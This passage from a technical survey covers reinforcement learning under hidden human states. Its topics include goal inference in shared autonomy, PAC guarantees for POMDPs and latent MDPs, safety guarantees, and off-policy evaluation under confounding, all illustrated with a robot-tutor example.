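The rewards also revealed much of the hidden information. In tag, the robot's reward at each step depended on its distance from the hidden player, so three measurements from different places could show where the player had been. In the block task, the reward depended on how close the robot's hand was to the block the person had chosen. A robot tutor has no comparable signal, because nobody scores each hint by how confused the child was.

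### Learned policies with named goals

Some recent methods combine the two approaches. The designer lists a few possible goals, and the robot learns how to act given its uncertainty about them.

*Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) treats goals as subtasks that a person and an AI agent can divide between them. The agent watches where the person goes and updates the probability that they are heading for each subtask. It assumes that the person takes the best action with probability q and otherwise picks any action at random. Suppose there are five possible moves, q is 0.8, and two equally likely subtasks lie in opposite directions. The best move then has probability 0.84 and each of the others 0.04, so one step to the left raises the probability of the left-hand subtask from 0.5 to 0.95. With q at 0.2,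 the same step raises it only to 0.69.

The agent's belief state contains these probabilities, the two positions, and a record of finished subtasks. Lin and colleagues prove that the next belief state depends only on the current one and the agent's action, so they can treat the problem as an MDP and apply deep reinforcement learning. They pre-train the policy on many kinds of simulated behaviour so that it can adapt to a new person without retraining. Their evidence comes from numerical experiments.

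Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, go a step further by letting reward adjust the goal estimate as well as the policy. Their system, BRACE, blends a user's command h with an expert command w:

action = (1 − γ)h + γw.

A neural network sets the level of assistance γ from the situation and the probabilities of all the goals. All the probabilities matter because the best γ can differ between goals. Suppose it is 0.2 for grasping a water glass and 0.8 for a small pill bottle, and the loss is the squared distance from the best value. If the glass has probability 0.55 and the bottle 0.45, using the best γ for the more likely goal gives an average loss of 0.16, while weighting both goals by their probabilities gives a γ of 0.47 and an average loss of 0.09.

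BRACE's success rate was 6.3% higher than that of the best existing methods, and its path efficiency was 41% higher. When the goal was very uncertain, it also finished 23% faster than systems that estimate the goal and then choose the assistance separately. The researchers trained it on simulated users, and their tests included a cursor task with a human in control. Their mathematical argument explains why using all the probabilities helps, but a system could use them all without end-to-end training.

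Language models can also supply the robot's model of the person. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, a language model predicts what a person would do for each possible target and compares the predictions with the person's actual moves. The robot starts by giving each of four possible targets a probability of 0.25. In the pilot with five people, the average probability of the correct target rose after each of the two updates. The designer still has to list the targets but does not have to write a rule for how people pursue them.

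### Data and unfamiliar partners

Learning a summary from scratch takes a lot of data. In the tag study, the robot played an average of about 680 rounds with each person under each method. Parekh and Losey acknowledge this problem and suggest training the robot with simulated people first. For the block task, they used 10,000 rounds with simulated people who copied the robot, avoided its last choice or ignored it. Training in simulation reduces the data needed from real people but reintroduces the designer's assumptions about how people behave. Recordings of earlier interactions could also provide training data.

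RILI can struggle with behaviour that was not in its training. It did worse than LILI with only one participant. With LILI, this person went through the blocks in order, as one of the simulated people had. With RILI, they started at the ends and worked inwards, which none of the simulated people had done. In another test, Parekh and Losey asked people online how they would evade the robot in the circle game and programmed simulated players to follow four of the suggested rules. RILI's performance dropped at first and recovered over 1,000 further rounds, longer than most people would tolerate from a household robot.

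Parekh and Losey also derive a limit on how badly RILI should do with new partners. If cost runs from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

average cost with new partners ≤ average cost with past partners + √[(K + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N],

where N is the number of past partners and K measures how far the learned vectors have moved from their default distribution. Even with K set to zero, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.49 after ten partners and 0.26 after 40. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 1,500 partners. The limit also applies only if the new partners come from the same population as the old ones.

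In the language-model pilot, a robot policy trained by reinforcement learning worked well with its training partner, another learned policy, but poorly with people. In simulation, the two policies finished all ten tasks in an average of five steps. Only one of five human participants finished with the robot. The other four gave up in frustration after eight to 14 steps, so the robot's 10.2-step average includes abandoned attempts. Average trust was 68.6 before the experiment, 57.1 after working with this robot and 84.9 after working with the language-model robot that estimated the person's target. The learned policy's input included only the current workspace, the remaining pieces and its own target. Because it had no access to earlier moves or messages, its failure is weak evidence about methods that learn from history.

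### What a person can inspect

Named states are easier to check. If a tutoring system displays "confused: 0.73", a teacher who knows the child can disagree. LILI's eight numbers have no labels, and retraining the network could produce different numbers for the same partner. Influence is also harder to notice without named states. In the circle game, LILI learned to trap its target, but it had no variable for influence that an engineer could have examined.

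A label can also be misleading. BRACE's training adjusts its goal probabilities partly to improve the assistance, so a goal displayed at 70% may no longer be the user's goal 70% of the time. As a compromise, researchers can let an algorithm find the states and then name them, as Zahedi and colleagues did with prosociality, but the names are still the researchers' interpretation.

### Direct comparisons

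Sagheb and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. Their planner has explicit hidden variables for the person's current strategy and for the rule the person uses to change it. Unlike RILI, it also models how its own actions could change that rule. They compared it with Parekh and Losey's method on a circle game, a driving task and a robot-arm task, using 50 simulated people for 100 encounters each. The explicit planner influenced the simulated people significantly more often in all three tasks.

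This result favours explicit models when the designer has a good idea of how people might change. In a related highway test, the planner's hidden variable covered the same two roles the researchers had programmed the simulated driver to switch between. A designer would not have that advantage with real people. A hundred encounters is also a short history for a learned encoder, given that RILI's simulations ran for 30,000.

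Sagheb and colleagues also argue that latent methods rely on a single best estimate and assume that uncertainty will disappear at the next step. The same simplification kept the shared-autonomy robot from assigning value to asking questions. This criticism applies more to LILI than to RILI, because RILI's policy receives a measure of uncertainty and could in principle learn to test its partner.

The same researchers tested their approach with real people, 11 walking near a drone and 20 driving in a simulator. Robots using it kept their influence over people better than robots that assumed people would always respond the same way, but neither study included a latent-vector method. Mun and colleagues likewise criticize latent methods for assuming that people adapt by a fixed rule, but they did not test one against BAIT.

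## When a learned policy can be guaranteed near-optimal

A user study shows how well a robot did with its participants, but a mathematical proof can also cover untested people who meet its assumptions. For a robot that learns by trial and error, the usual result is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee.

In *A PAC RL Algorithm for Episodic POMDPs*, Guo, Doroudi and Brunskill (2016) define the guarantee to mean that, with high probability, the learner chooses near-optimal actions on all but a limited number of steps. This number, called the sample complexity, may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. It can grow with the square or even the twelfth power of the number of states, but it can't double with every state added.

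The definition uses two small numbers, where ε is how far the expected reward may fall below the best possible and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, a tutor might have at least a 95% chance of coming within one point of the best policy's expected reward in all but 5,000 sessions, with no limit on how badly it does in those 5,000.

### Counting visits

Such guarantees are easier to prove for an MDP because the learner can count how often an action taken in one state leads to another. Suppose the tutor could see whether a child was confused. Each time it gave a confused child a hint, it could record whether the confusion cleared. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 such records are enough to estimate the probability that a hint clears the confusion to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. With two states and two actions there are four probabilities to learn, and about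 1,000 records in total are enough for all of them together. The tutor can also use the counts to choose what to try next. If it has rarely waited when a child was confused, it can wait the next time.

The real tutor can't keep these counts, because it can't observe which children were confused when it gave the hint. It does observe complete histories and could treat each one as a state, but ten exchanges allow 62 billion histories. That number grows exponentially with session length, so this approach gives no PAC guarantee.

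### A combination lock

For some POMDPs, no method can avoid the exponential growth. The standard example is a combination lock, and *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with only two hidden states at each step.

In tutoring terms, a session has ten steps, and the robot chooses one of four actions at each of the first nine. The child starts the session following the lesson. At each step, only one action keeps the child following, and after any other action the child stops following for the rest of the session. The child behaves exactly the same either way until a test at the end, which scores 1 if the child followed throughout and 0 otherwise.

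There are 4^9, or 262,144, action sequences, and a failed test rules out only one. Trying them in random order takes about 131,000 sessions on average. Each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by four, so a 20-step session has about 275 billion. If the robot could see when it lost the child, each failure would rule out one action at a known step, and the robot would find the whole sequence after at most 27 failures.

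More varied behaviour would not necessarily help. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) constructs a lock whose observations change randomly at each step, so they contain no information about whether the sequence of actions so far is correct.

The lock rules out a polynomial guarantee for all POMDPs, although few real children are this hard to read and one wrong hint seldom ruins a lesson. A useful theorem therefore has to assume something about how much a person's behaviour reveals. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that researchers generally take this approach, looking for classes of problems in which observations contain enough information to recover a compact hidden state.

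Even with a perfect model, computing the best policy for a general POMDP is hard. The problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving such problems. Most of the theorems that follow bound the number of sessions and do not address computing time.

### Three assumptions about people

Guo, Doroudi and Brunskill gave the first PAC guarantee for POMDPs with repeated sessions. It rests on three assumptions:

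- The robot performs the same task over and over, in sessions with a fixed number of steps, and each session starts from the same belief.
- Every hidden state has some chance of occurring within two steps of the start.
- For every action, the transition matrix has full rank, and the observation and reward matrices have full column rank.

Each matrix is a table of probabilities with one column for each hidden state. Full column rank means no column is a weighted combination of the others. For the observation matrix, this means that people in one state behave differently, on average, from any mixture of people in other states.

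If a person's intent stays fixed throughout the session, the transition condition holds automatically, because each state leads only to itself and the columns are therefore all different. The researchers had such cases in mind: systems that learn a user's preferences, spoken-dialogue systems, medical diagnosis, and robots that model a co-worker's preferences.

The condition can also hold when states change. It holds for the tutor's hint, which clears up confusion only half the time. It would fail for a perfect hint, because every child would be following afterwards, whatever their state before. The two columns would then be identical, and the child's later behaviour would not reveal whether they had been confused. So making an action more effective can mean that the theorem no longer applies.

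The observation condition fails when two mental states produce the same behaviour, as when a lowered brow accompanies both confusion and concentration. It also fails when a mixture of states produces the same behaviour as another state. Suppose confused children pause 80% of the time, children who are following pause 30% of the time, and tired children pause 55% of the time. A group that is half confused and half following would also pause 55% of the time, so the share of children pausing at any one moment can't distinguish it from a group of tired children. The condition requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states, so a tutor that records only "pause" or "no pause" can meet it with at most two hidden states.

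The researchers consider the reward condition usually trivial to meet, because a designer can divide a numerical reward into as many levels as needed. But extra levels don't help if the reward is the same in every state. In the hint example, waiting scores 0 whether or not the child is confused, so the robot can't use that reward to tell the two states apart, and the condition fails.

The two-step condition fits a person who arrives with one of several possible goals, but it excludes trust that only a long run of successes can build.

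### Learning from triples

The algorithm, EEPORL, explores for a fixed number of sessions and then uses what it has learned. In each exploratory session, it picks the first two actions at random, and each of the next two tends to repeat the action from two steps earlier. With four actions to choose from, it might repeat that action with probability 0.625 and pick each of the others with probability 0.125. These choices don't depend on what the person does. The proof holds whatever the algorithm does in the rest of the session.

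The algorithm keeps three overlapping records from these four steps. Each contains an action, the reward and observation that came with it, and the next action. The algorithm never observes which state a child was in. But because every session starts from the same belief, many hints go to confused children and many to children who are following. The method of moments separates the two groups by how often particular records occur together.

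A simpler example shows why it needs triples. Suppose a class has two kinds of pupil, and each pupil has a fixed chance of answering any question correctly. 60% of answers are right, and 45% of pupils get both of any two questions right. These figures could come from a class where half the pupils are right 90% of the time and the other half 30%, or from one where 36% of the pupils are always right and the rest are right 37.5% of the time.

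Results on three questions can distinguish the two classes. In the first class, 37.8% of pupils would get all three right, and in the second 39.4%. Detecting such a small gap takes a lot of data. A researcher would have to test about 3,800 pupils before the difference of 1.6 percentage points was twice the standard error.

### Matching the labels

The method of moments finds the hidden states in an arbitrary order. If the algorithm fitted a separate model for each action, "state 1" could mean "confused" in the model for hints and "following" in the model for waiting. It could then predict the effect of one hint, but not of a hint followed by a wait, because it couldn't match the states in one model to those in the other.

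Guo, Doroudi and Brunskill redefine the hidden state as a combination of the last action, the person's new state and the next action. With 4 actions and 3 mental states, there are 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 combinations. The algorithm estimates them all in a single model, so their order is consistent. Matching states by their starting probabilities would also work, but only if those probabilities are clearly different.

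The robot observes its own actions, so it can label each combination with the two actions involved. A combination that includes "hint, then wait" can produce only records that include "hint, then wait". The algorithm looks for a large entry in each column of the estimated observation matrix and reads the actions from it. This sorts the 48 combinations into 16 groups of three. The estimated transitions then show how each state in the "hint, then wait" group leads to states in the "wait, then hint" group. The algorithm does not determine which of the three states is confusion, and it only needs to track each one from step to step.

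### Nine trillion sessions

The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reward is within ε of the best possible on all but a number of sessions that is at most a constant times

D × (|A| |S|)^12 × (|R| |Z|)^4 × H^4 V^2 / (C^2 ε^2 σ_T^6 (σ_R σ_Z)^8).

Here D depends only on δ, H is the length of a session, and V is the largest possible total reward. |A|, |R|, |Z| and |S| are the numbers of actions, reward levels, observations and hidden states. The three σ terms are the smallest singular values of the transition, reward and observation matrices. Each is zero when its rank condition fails and small when the condition barely holds. C is a similar term from the method of moments.

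With 4 actions and 3 hidden states, |A|^12 × |S|^12 is about 9 trillion, before the other factors are included. The σ terms can matter even more. With the tutor's original figures of 80% and 30%, σ_Z is about 0.5, and dividing by its eighth power multiplies the bound by 270. If children who are following paused 70% of the time instead of 30%, σ_Z would fall to about 0.09 and the factor would rise to 246 million.

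The researchers concede that applying the bound directly would require an impractical number of samples, as would most PAC bounds for fully observed problems. The bound is an upper limit, so the algorithm might perform well much sooner, but a designer cannot tell from the theorem when that will happen. Until exploration ends, every session includes actions chosen without regard to the person.

The theorem is more useful for showing how the bound grows with session length. Going from 10 steps per session to 20 multiplies the bound by 16, or by 64 if the largest possible reward also doubles. The same increase in steps makes the combination lock about a million times harder. So when people's behaviour reveals enough about their state, longer sessions need not make learning exponentially harder.

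### Weaker conditions

Jin and colleagues later dropped the two-step condition and the condition on transitions, so a perfect hint is no longer a problem. They still required the observation matrix to have full column rank, with a smallest singular value of at least α. They call such problems undercomplete, meaning they have no more hidden states than possible observations. The number of sessions needed is then a polynomial in the problem size and 1/α, divided by ε^2.

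The algorithm keeps a set of all the models that are still consistent with the data, picks the one that predicts the highest achievable reward, and follows the best policy for that model. If the actual reward is lower than predicted, the new data help to rule the model out. This optimism avoids a problem with random exploration, which could take exponentially long to reach a state that requires a precise series of actions. The algorithm also tolerates errors about states that people rarely enter, because such errors have little effect on the expected reward.

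Liu and colleagues extended the result to problems with more hidden states than observations. Their condition, called weakly revealing, requires the next m observations, rather than a single one, to distinguish the states. It can hold even if only one sequence of actions reveals the difference. For example, the aggressive and conservative drivers in the lane-changing simulation reacted differently only once the robot car began to move over.

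The number of sessions needed includes a factor that grows like A^m, where A is the number of actions and m is the number of observations it takes to tell states apart. Some problems provably need at least about A^(m−1) sessions, and *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) strengthens that result considerably. With four actions, states that can be told apart within three observations could require about 16 sessions by this measure, and those that take six observations about 1,000. The algorithm also has to finish many sessions with random actions to reveal the differences between states, and a driver or a child would have to put up with those actions.

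*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes a trade-off between accuracy and data for problems in which each observation almost reveals the hidden state. The policy's shortfall from optimal is at most (8e)^(L/3) times a polynomial factor, where e measures how far the observations are from perfect and L sets how much history the learner uses. If e is 0.01, increasing L by three multiplies the exponential term by 0.08, but the data required grow exponentially with L. The bound is no longer useful once e reaches 1/8. Pauses mislead the tutor about 20% of the time with confused children and 30% with the others, which is well above that threshold.

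Researchers are still trying to loosen the rank conditions, as in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026). *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) studies the related question of when a model that fits the data well must also have the right parameters.

### People of unknown type

Many robots work with a new person in each session, and that person's type stays the same until the session ends. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) studies this case. Each session starts with a person drawn at random from M types. The robot can observe everything about the task except the person's type, which determines how the person responds to its actions.

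Even when a person has a fixed type rather than a changing mood, the number of sessions needed in the worst case is still exponential in the number of types. Some problems require at least about (SA/M)^M / ε^2 sessions, where S is the number of visible states, A is the number of actions, M is the number of types, and ε is the allowed shortfall from the optimal reward. With 10 visible states and 4 actions, (SA/M)^M is 400 for two types and 32,768 for five. The hard case is another combination lock, in which one sequence of M actions earns a reward with one type of person and all other sequences earn no reward and give no information.

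The researchers found two ways round this. One is for the robot to learn the person's type after each session. Over K sessions, the total reward lost compared with a good planner that already had the right model is then at most about

HS√(MAHK),

so the average loss per session halves each time the number of sessions quadruples. A questionnaire or test at the end could supply the type, provided its results were accurate. This is a much smaller demand than having to know the type in advance, and it requires no assumption about how differently the types behave.

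The other way is to infer the type from behaviour. This requires any two types to respond differently, by at least some fixed amount, to every action in every situation. The drivers who behave alike while the robot car waits would not meet this condition. The sessions must also have a minimum length, which grows 16-fold when the difference between types halves. The algorithm also needs a fairly accurate initial model, or further assumptions that let it build one.

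Kwon and colleagues tested how much that starting model matters on random problems with seven types, 15 visible states and three actions. When the type was revealed after each session, the program reached the best policy. When it had to infer the type from a poor starting model, it settled on a worse policy. With a good starting model, it did as well as when the type was revealed.

*RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) later dropped the assumption that different types behave differently. Its algorithm evaluates new policies with data recorded under old ones, and the number of samples it needs is a polynomial in S and A, raised to the power M. This roughly matches the lower bound, so the algorithm is practical for a handful of types at best. According to *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024), researchers still don't fully understand which conditions make efficient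 learning possible.

### Feedback that depends on a person's state

The theorems of Jin, Liu and their colleagues assume that the robot can calculate its reward from what it observes, which excludes cases where a person's satisfaction depends on a hidden mood. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) addresses such cases. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models on people's ratings.

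In one model, the learner observes the state of the task, such as the text written so far, but not the reader's changing internal state, such as amusement or frustration. The reader gives feedback at p of the H steps. The internal state can depend on everything that has happened so far, so it need not be Markov, as the state in a POMDP must be.

The result limits regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy over all T sessions. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret is at most

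(pS√(HA) + Σ √(d_E d_C)) √T,

where the sum runs over the steps with feedback. The first part is the cost of learning how the task works, and it is polynomial. The second is the cost of learning how people give feedback. It depends on the range of possible explanations that the designer allows: d_C measures how many there are, and d_E how long they can go on surprising the learner.

The second part can still be exponential. Suppose the combination lock has 20 digits with four options each, and opens only at the end. The measure of difficulty is about 4^20, or a trillion, and no algorithm can avoid it. If the lock clicks after each correct digit, a different algorithm in the same paper reduces this measure to 4, even if some of the clicks are too faint to hear. A child who showed after each step whether the lesson still made sense could help a tutor in the same way.

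People often find it easier to compare two behaviours than to score one. Kausik and colleagues show that a learner can't simply treat the comparison as a score, because it would learn to present one good behaviour and one terrible one, the pair that produces the clearest preference. Their learner instead offers only behaviours that might still be the best, and chooses the pair whose comparison is most uncertain.

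The assumptions suit a person rating text better than one working beside a robot. The proofs assume that the internal state affects the feedback but not the visible course of the task, whereas a child's confusion affects both. They also assume that the visible history fully determines the internal state, so two children who had the same lesson would have to be equally confused.

### Wrong models and changing people

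None of these guarantees holds if the model is badly wrong. Kausik and colleagues assume that the true explanation is among those the designer allowed, and the POMDP theorems assume that the designer has specified the right number of hidden states.

More data won't correct such a mistake. Suppose half of all children are careful and pause 70% of the time even when they are following, while the others pause 30% of the time. A tutor whose model has only two states, confused and following, will learn the 50% average for children who are following. After one pause, its belief that a child is confused rises from 0.5 to 0.62, just above the 0.6 at which it gives a hint. For a careful child the correct figure is 0.53, which is below that threshold, so the tutor will still be interrupting careful children unnecessarily after a million sessions.

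Some researchers study less severe errors. For example, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) addresses learning people's preferences with only an approximate model of how the situation changes.

The theorems don't cover people who change from one session to the next. They allow a person's state to change during a session, but each new session must start from the same belief and follow the same probabilities. Real people remember earlier sessions, which can break this assumption. The drivers who kept meeting the same robot car learned to avoid it, so their last encounter did not follow the same probabilities as their first.

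A designer could treat all the encounters with one person as a single, much longer session and include the person's learning in the hidden state. But the robot would then get only one session from each person. The theorems measure data in sessions, so this would make the shortage of data worse.

### Guaranteeing safety instead

A designer can instead guarantee that the robot stays safe for every human behaviour in a chosen set, without guaranteeing near-optimal reward. The safety guarantee doesn't require estimating how likely each behaviour is or what the person is thinking.

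Suppose a person's hand never moves faster than 2 metres per second, and a robot arm moves at up to 1 metre per second and takes 0.3 seconds to stop. While the arm is stopping, the hand can cover 0.6 metres and the arm 0.3. If the arm begins to stop whenever the gap shrinks to 0.9 metres, it will always stop before they touch. This guarantee requires no training sessions, and it holds even for people who are confused, distrustful or have changed since yesterday, as long as nobody exceeds the speed limit.

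The designer still has to guess how people can move, but that is easier to measure than what they think. A larger set of behaviours makes the guarantee more reliable but the robot less useful. If the set for a robot car includes drivers who may accelerate hard at any moment, the car might never find a safe gap in heavy traffic, and other drivers will learn that it always gives way. The approach is also of little use for the tutor, because a limit of one hint per minute would hold for every child but wouldn't improve the timing of the hints.

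Some methods calculate the probability that a policy will meet a designer's requirements. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner that accepts requirements about trust as well as the task. In one example, an automated car must visit three junctions in order, keep the driver's trust from falling below 2 on a seven-point scale, and finish with at least a 50% chance that trust is 6 or 7. The planner looks for the policy most likely to meet all the requirements. The study tested this approach with 21 people in a driving simulator. The calculated probability is only as accurate as the planner's model of trust, and the chosen policy can still fail to meet the requirements.

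*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) concerns limits on the average amount of harm. In its simulation, an agent that cannot see its exact position tries to reach a goal on a 49-cell grid while keeping the expected number of visits to unsafe cells below a threshold. Because such a limit applies only to the average, a robot that hit one person in every thousand handovers could satisfy it, whereas the 0.9-metre rule would not allow the robot to hit anyone within the speed limit.

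A robot can also learn a policy that uses only the actions a safety rule permits. The best policy it can learn this way may be much worse than the best policy overall. The rule can even block actions that would reveal a person's state. For example, a robot car that isn't allowed to start changing lanes in front of another driver can't find out which drivers would slow down.

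## Learning and judging policies from recorded interactions

The algorithms behind those guarantees learn by trying actions on people, often at random. A designer who already has recordings of a robot or a human teacher at work may be able to avoid some of this experimentation. In off-policy evaluation, the designer uses data recorded under one policy to estimate how well a new one would do. In offline reinforcement learning, a program also learns the new policy from the recordings.

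The main advantage of using recorded interactions is that no one has to interact with a bad policy. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (2023) notes that collecting new data can be expensive or unsafe, and Mandel (2015), in *Towards More Practical Reinforcement Learning*, calls evaluation from earlier data critical in healthcare and education. Live trials can also be slow. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relied on logs and human evaluation because a randomized trial would have needed many players and might have taken a long time to show any difference.

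### Reweighting recorded episodes

The standard method, importance sampling, weights each recorded episode by how much more or less likely it would have been under the new policy. If h is the history before a step, the probability of a whole episode is the product, over its steps, of

π(action | h) × P(next observation, reward | h, action).

The policy π determines the first factor, and the person and the task determine the second. When the designer divides the episode's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, the second factors cancel and leave the weight

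w = Π π_new(action | h) / π_old(action | h).

The designer therefore needs no model of the person. The estimate is the average of w × R over the recorded episodes, where R is an episode's total reward. It is right on average because

Σ P_old(episode) × [P_new(episode) / P_old(episode)] × R = Σ P_new(episode) × R,

with both sums running over all possible episodes.

Suppose a robot tutor chose at random, giving a hint half the time and waiting the other half, and the designer wants to evaluate a policy that gives hints 80% of the time. Each recorded hint gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each recorded wait gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A designer who doesn't know the tutor's original probabilities can estimate them from the data, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

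The old policy must sometimes have taken each action that the new one might take, or calculating the weight means dividing by zero. Singh, Roy and Chanel (2022) faced this problem in *POMDP-Based Adaptive Interaction*, where they planned when to withhold drone requests from a busy pilot. The study that supplied their data had shown every request immediately, so they had to write the effect of withholding one into their model by hand. They also assumed that withholding a request would not change the pilot's workload, which the system estimated from heart signals with only about 60% accuracy for new users. They needed a live experiment to find out whether the adaptive system helped, and its 13 participants reported less workload and flew better with the system.

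### One episode in a million

Even when the old policy tried every action, the share of recorded episodes useful for judging a new policy falls quickly as episodes get longer. Suppose the old policy chose uniformly at random among 4 actions and the new policy is deterministic. The probability that they agree on all 10 steps of an episode is 1 in 4^10, or 1 in 1,048,576. A matching episode gets a weight of 1,048,576, and all others get zero. With 1,000 recorded episodes and a reward of 1 for success, the estimate is zero at least 99.9% of the time. If one successful episode matches, the estimate is about 1,049, although the true value can't exceed 1.

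Small changes to a policy are much easier to evaluate. If the new policy keeps the old one's random choices at nine steps and makes its own choice at the tenth, one recorded episode in four matches it. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) reports the same pattern in tutoring. As the new policy moves away from the old one, estimation methods give conflicting results and the effective sample size falls, so the weighted data carry only as much information as a smaller number of ordinary episodes would. The paper recommends that tutoring systems explore deliberately while recording, so that some students get actions other than the one the system rates highest.

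Designers can also accept a slight bias in return for a steadier estimate. Weighted importance sampling does this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which keeps the estimate within the range of recorded rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023) used this method to compare policies for its next experiment, repeatedly splitting the students at random into one half for training and one for evaluation. In most splits, a policy that imitated the recorded decisions had a higher estimate than the original policy.

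Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the actions that came before it. For a reward after three steps, only those three actions then have to match, which happens in one episode in 64. This doesn't help when a person gives a single rating at the end, so *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* reconstructs a reward for each step, requiring these rewards to add up to the rating.

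The chess study had sequences of 256 puzzles, far too long to use weights for the full sequence, so it weighted each step separately and kept every weight between 0.1 and 10. This makes the estimate much more stable but ignores how a player's earlier puzzles would have changed later situations.

### When the teacher saw more than the log

A different problem arises if a human teacher chose the recorded actions after seeing something that the log omits. Suppose half the children are confused and half are following, and the rewards are the same as in the original hint example. The teacher can see which children are confused, and gives hints to 90% of them and to 10% of the others. A thousand sessions then look like this:

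| Child's state (not in the log) | Hints | Waits |
|---|---|---|
| Confused | 450, scoring +4 each | 50, scoring 0 |
| Following | 50, scoring −6 each | 450, scoring 0 |

The log contains 500 hints and 500 waits, so a designer who sees only the actions and scores would take the teacher's probability of giving a hint to be 0.5. Under a policy of always giving hints, each recorded hint then has a weight of 2, and the estimate is

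2 × (450 × 4 − 50 × 6) / 1,000 = +3.

A robot that always gave hints would average 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, which is worse than the estimate of 0 for always waiting. Hints look better than waiting in the recorded data because the teacher gave them mostly to confused children, and the designer has credited that success to the hints themselves. Recording more sessions in the same way would not correct this error.

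Statisticians call this confounding. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, give the example of learning to drive from traffic-camera footage. If tired drivers go more slowly and have more accidents, driving fast will look safe to anyone who can't tell which drivers were tired.

The error can grow quickly with the number of decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which a coin toss settles the outcome in advance, so the success rate is 50% whatever actions are taken. Suppose someone who knows the result chooses action 1 two-thirds of the time when the outcome will be good and one-third of the time when it will be bad. Importance sampling then estimates that always choosing action 1 succeeds 67% of the time with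 one decision and 99.9% of the time with ten.

Confounding does not arise if a robot chose the recorded actions and the log contains everything the robot used to choose them. *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (2025) treats this case as a separate, easier problem, although existing guarantees still weaken quickly when the new policy depends on more than a short history. A designer can't remove confounding by treating a visible sign, such as a pause, as the hidden state. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) points out that this substitution gives biased estimates.

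### Recording what the teacher saw

The most direct remedy is to add the missing information to the log. In the tutoring example, an observer could mark which children were confused. The designer would then divide by the teacher's actual probabilities, 0.9 for hints to confused children and 0.1 for hints to the others:

(450 × 4 / 0.9 − 50 × 6 / 0.1) / 1,000 = −1,

which is correct.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for systems that will not have the extra information when they are in use. The corrected weights remove the bias, but the robot still loses any benefit of having that information during use. In this example, a tutor that could detect confusion perfectly would average +2, while one with no evidence about it could average at most 0.

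Kim and colleagues tested both effects in an Alzheimer's disease simulator. Correcting the weights barely changed the learned treatment policy's performance. Letting the policy use the patient's disease subtype raised its value by about 6 points, while a cognitive test score and four biomarkers each produced no measurable gain. A designer could use the same comparison to decide which sensor to put on a robot.

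### Limiting the hidden influence

If nobody can recover the missing information, the designer can assume a limit on its influence. Namkoong and colleagues use a number Γ, the largest factor by which the hidden information can change the odds of one action over another. Their simplest lower bound divides the contribution of positive rewards by Γ and multiplies that of negative rewards by Γ. In the tutoring log these contributions are 3.6 and −0.6, so always giving hints is worth at least

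3.6/Γ − 0.6Γ.

This stays above 0, the value of waiting, until Γ reaches about 2.4. But the teacher's odds of giving a hint were 9 to 1 with confused children and 1 to 9 with the others, so the true Γ is 81. A designer who assumed a Γ of 2 would still choose the wrong policy, and one who allowed for a Γ of 81 would get a range too wide to be useful.

Namkoong and colleagues derive a tighter bound for cases where the hidden information affected only one decision. They tested it in a simulation of language therapy for minimally verbal children with autism. One policy began with a therapist and gave a speech device to slow responders at week 12, and the other used the device from the start. In the simulated records, clinicians had given the device at week 12 to children they privately expected to benefit. Standard evaluation favoured adding the device later, even when that policy was worse.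 With Γ set to 2, the new bound showed that the clinicians' judgement could account for the whole apparent advantage.

A tutor who watches a child's face has hidden information at every step, and Namkoong and colleagues consider evaluation almost always unreliable in such cases. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives bounds for long-running tasks and notes that hidden influences are typical in fields such as healthcare, where experiments are hardest to justify. When the bounds are wide, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* advises collecting data that would resolve the hidden influence before trusting the evaluation.

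### Observations as stand-ins

Tennenholtz and colleagues avoid choosing a limit by using the observations before and after each change of state as two imperfect views of it. Their method needs at least as many possible observations as hidden states. For each action, it must also be able to invert a table of the probabilities of the next observation given the last one. With two observations, such as a long pause and a short one, the table can be inverted only if the chance of a long pause depends on whether the last pause was long.

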